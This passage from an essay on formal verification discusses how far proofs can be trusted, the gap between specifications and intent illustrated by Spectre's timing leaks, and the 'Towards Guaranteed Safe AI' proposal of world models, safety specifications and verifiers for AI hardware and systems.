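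MacKenzie recounts how De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, rework it and use it elsewhere, and that nobody would do this with long, unreadable proofs about programs. Proof checkers have largely resolved this objection for the individual steps of a proof, but it still applies to specifications. Many companies and researchers read and use the RISC-V specification, and they have reason to report its errors. A specification that a model has just generated for one controller has had no such readers, and the engineer who approves it may be the only person who ever reads it.

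### Guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers hope to use the same pattern well beyond circuits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to it, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification under the world model. In a circuit proof, the assumptions about the inputs serve as a very small world model, the assertions are the specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

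CircuitProver's results show rapid progress on the verifier. Hardware for AI is a natural place to start, because RTL has an exact meaning and many useful requirements are narrow. For instance, a chip maker might want a proof that one customer's data can never affect what another customer observes. Granite's theorem is similar, but it covers a far smaller processor than those in a data centre.

In Cohn's argument, the difficulty lies in connecting the specification with what people want and the model with the physical world, and a stronger verifier helps with neither. Spectre shows how the second connection can fail. Before 2018, a world model based on the instruction set would have looked complete to most programmers, and a proof that used it would have been valid. The guarantee would still have failed to protect secrets, because the model left out timing.

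*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates some of this. It requires a world model only detailed enough for the property in question, and one that overestimates possible effects where that is feasible. It also allows a distribution over several world models or specifications. Suppose a team gives 70% probability to the reading of the counter request in which clear has priority, and 30% to the reading in which an event still counts. A circuit proved correct for only the first reading would then get a figure of 70%, which is much more useful than a bare "verified" because such a low number would prompt somebody to ask the customer which reading was intended.

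A guarantee calculated over a distribution of specifications accounts only for doubts that somebody has written down. If every specification leaves out timing, the guarantee can be close to 100% even when the circuit leaks secrets through its timing. Overestimating has the same limit, since a team can only overestimate effects that its model represents. Some leakage contracts now include timing because researchers first found these leaks in real processors.

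The problem is worse for AI systems that act in the world. A processor has a fixed set of wires, so a team can at least list the outputs and compare all of them. Nobody can list all the effects of an AI system that advises people or runs a business, and people disagree about which effects are acceptable. Guarantees about narrow properties of AI hardware therefore seem achievable, and they would be useful even if nobody could satisfactorily specify how the AI running on it should behave. But a system could satisfy all these guarantees and still do serious harm through behaviour they don't cover.
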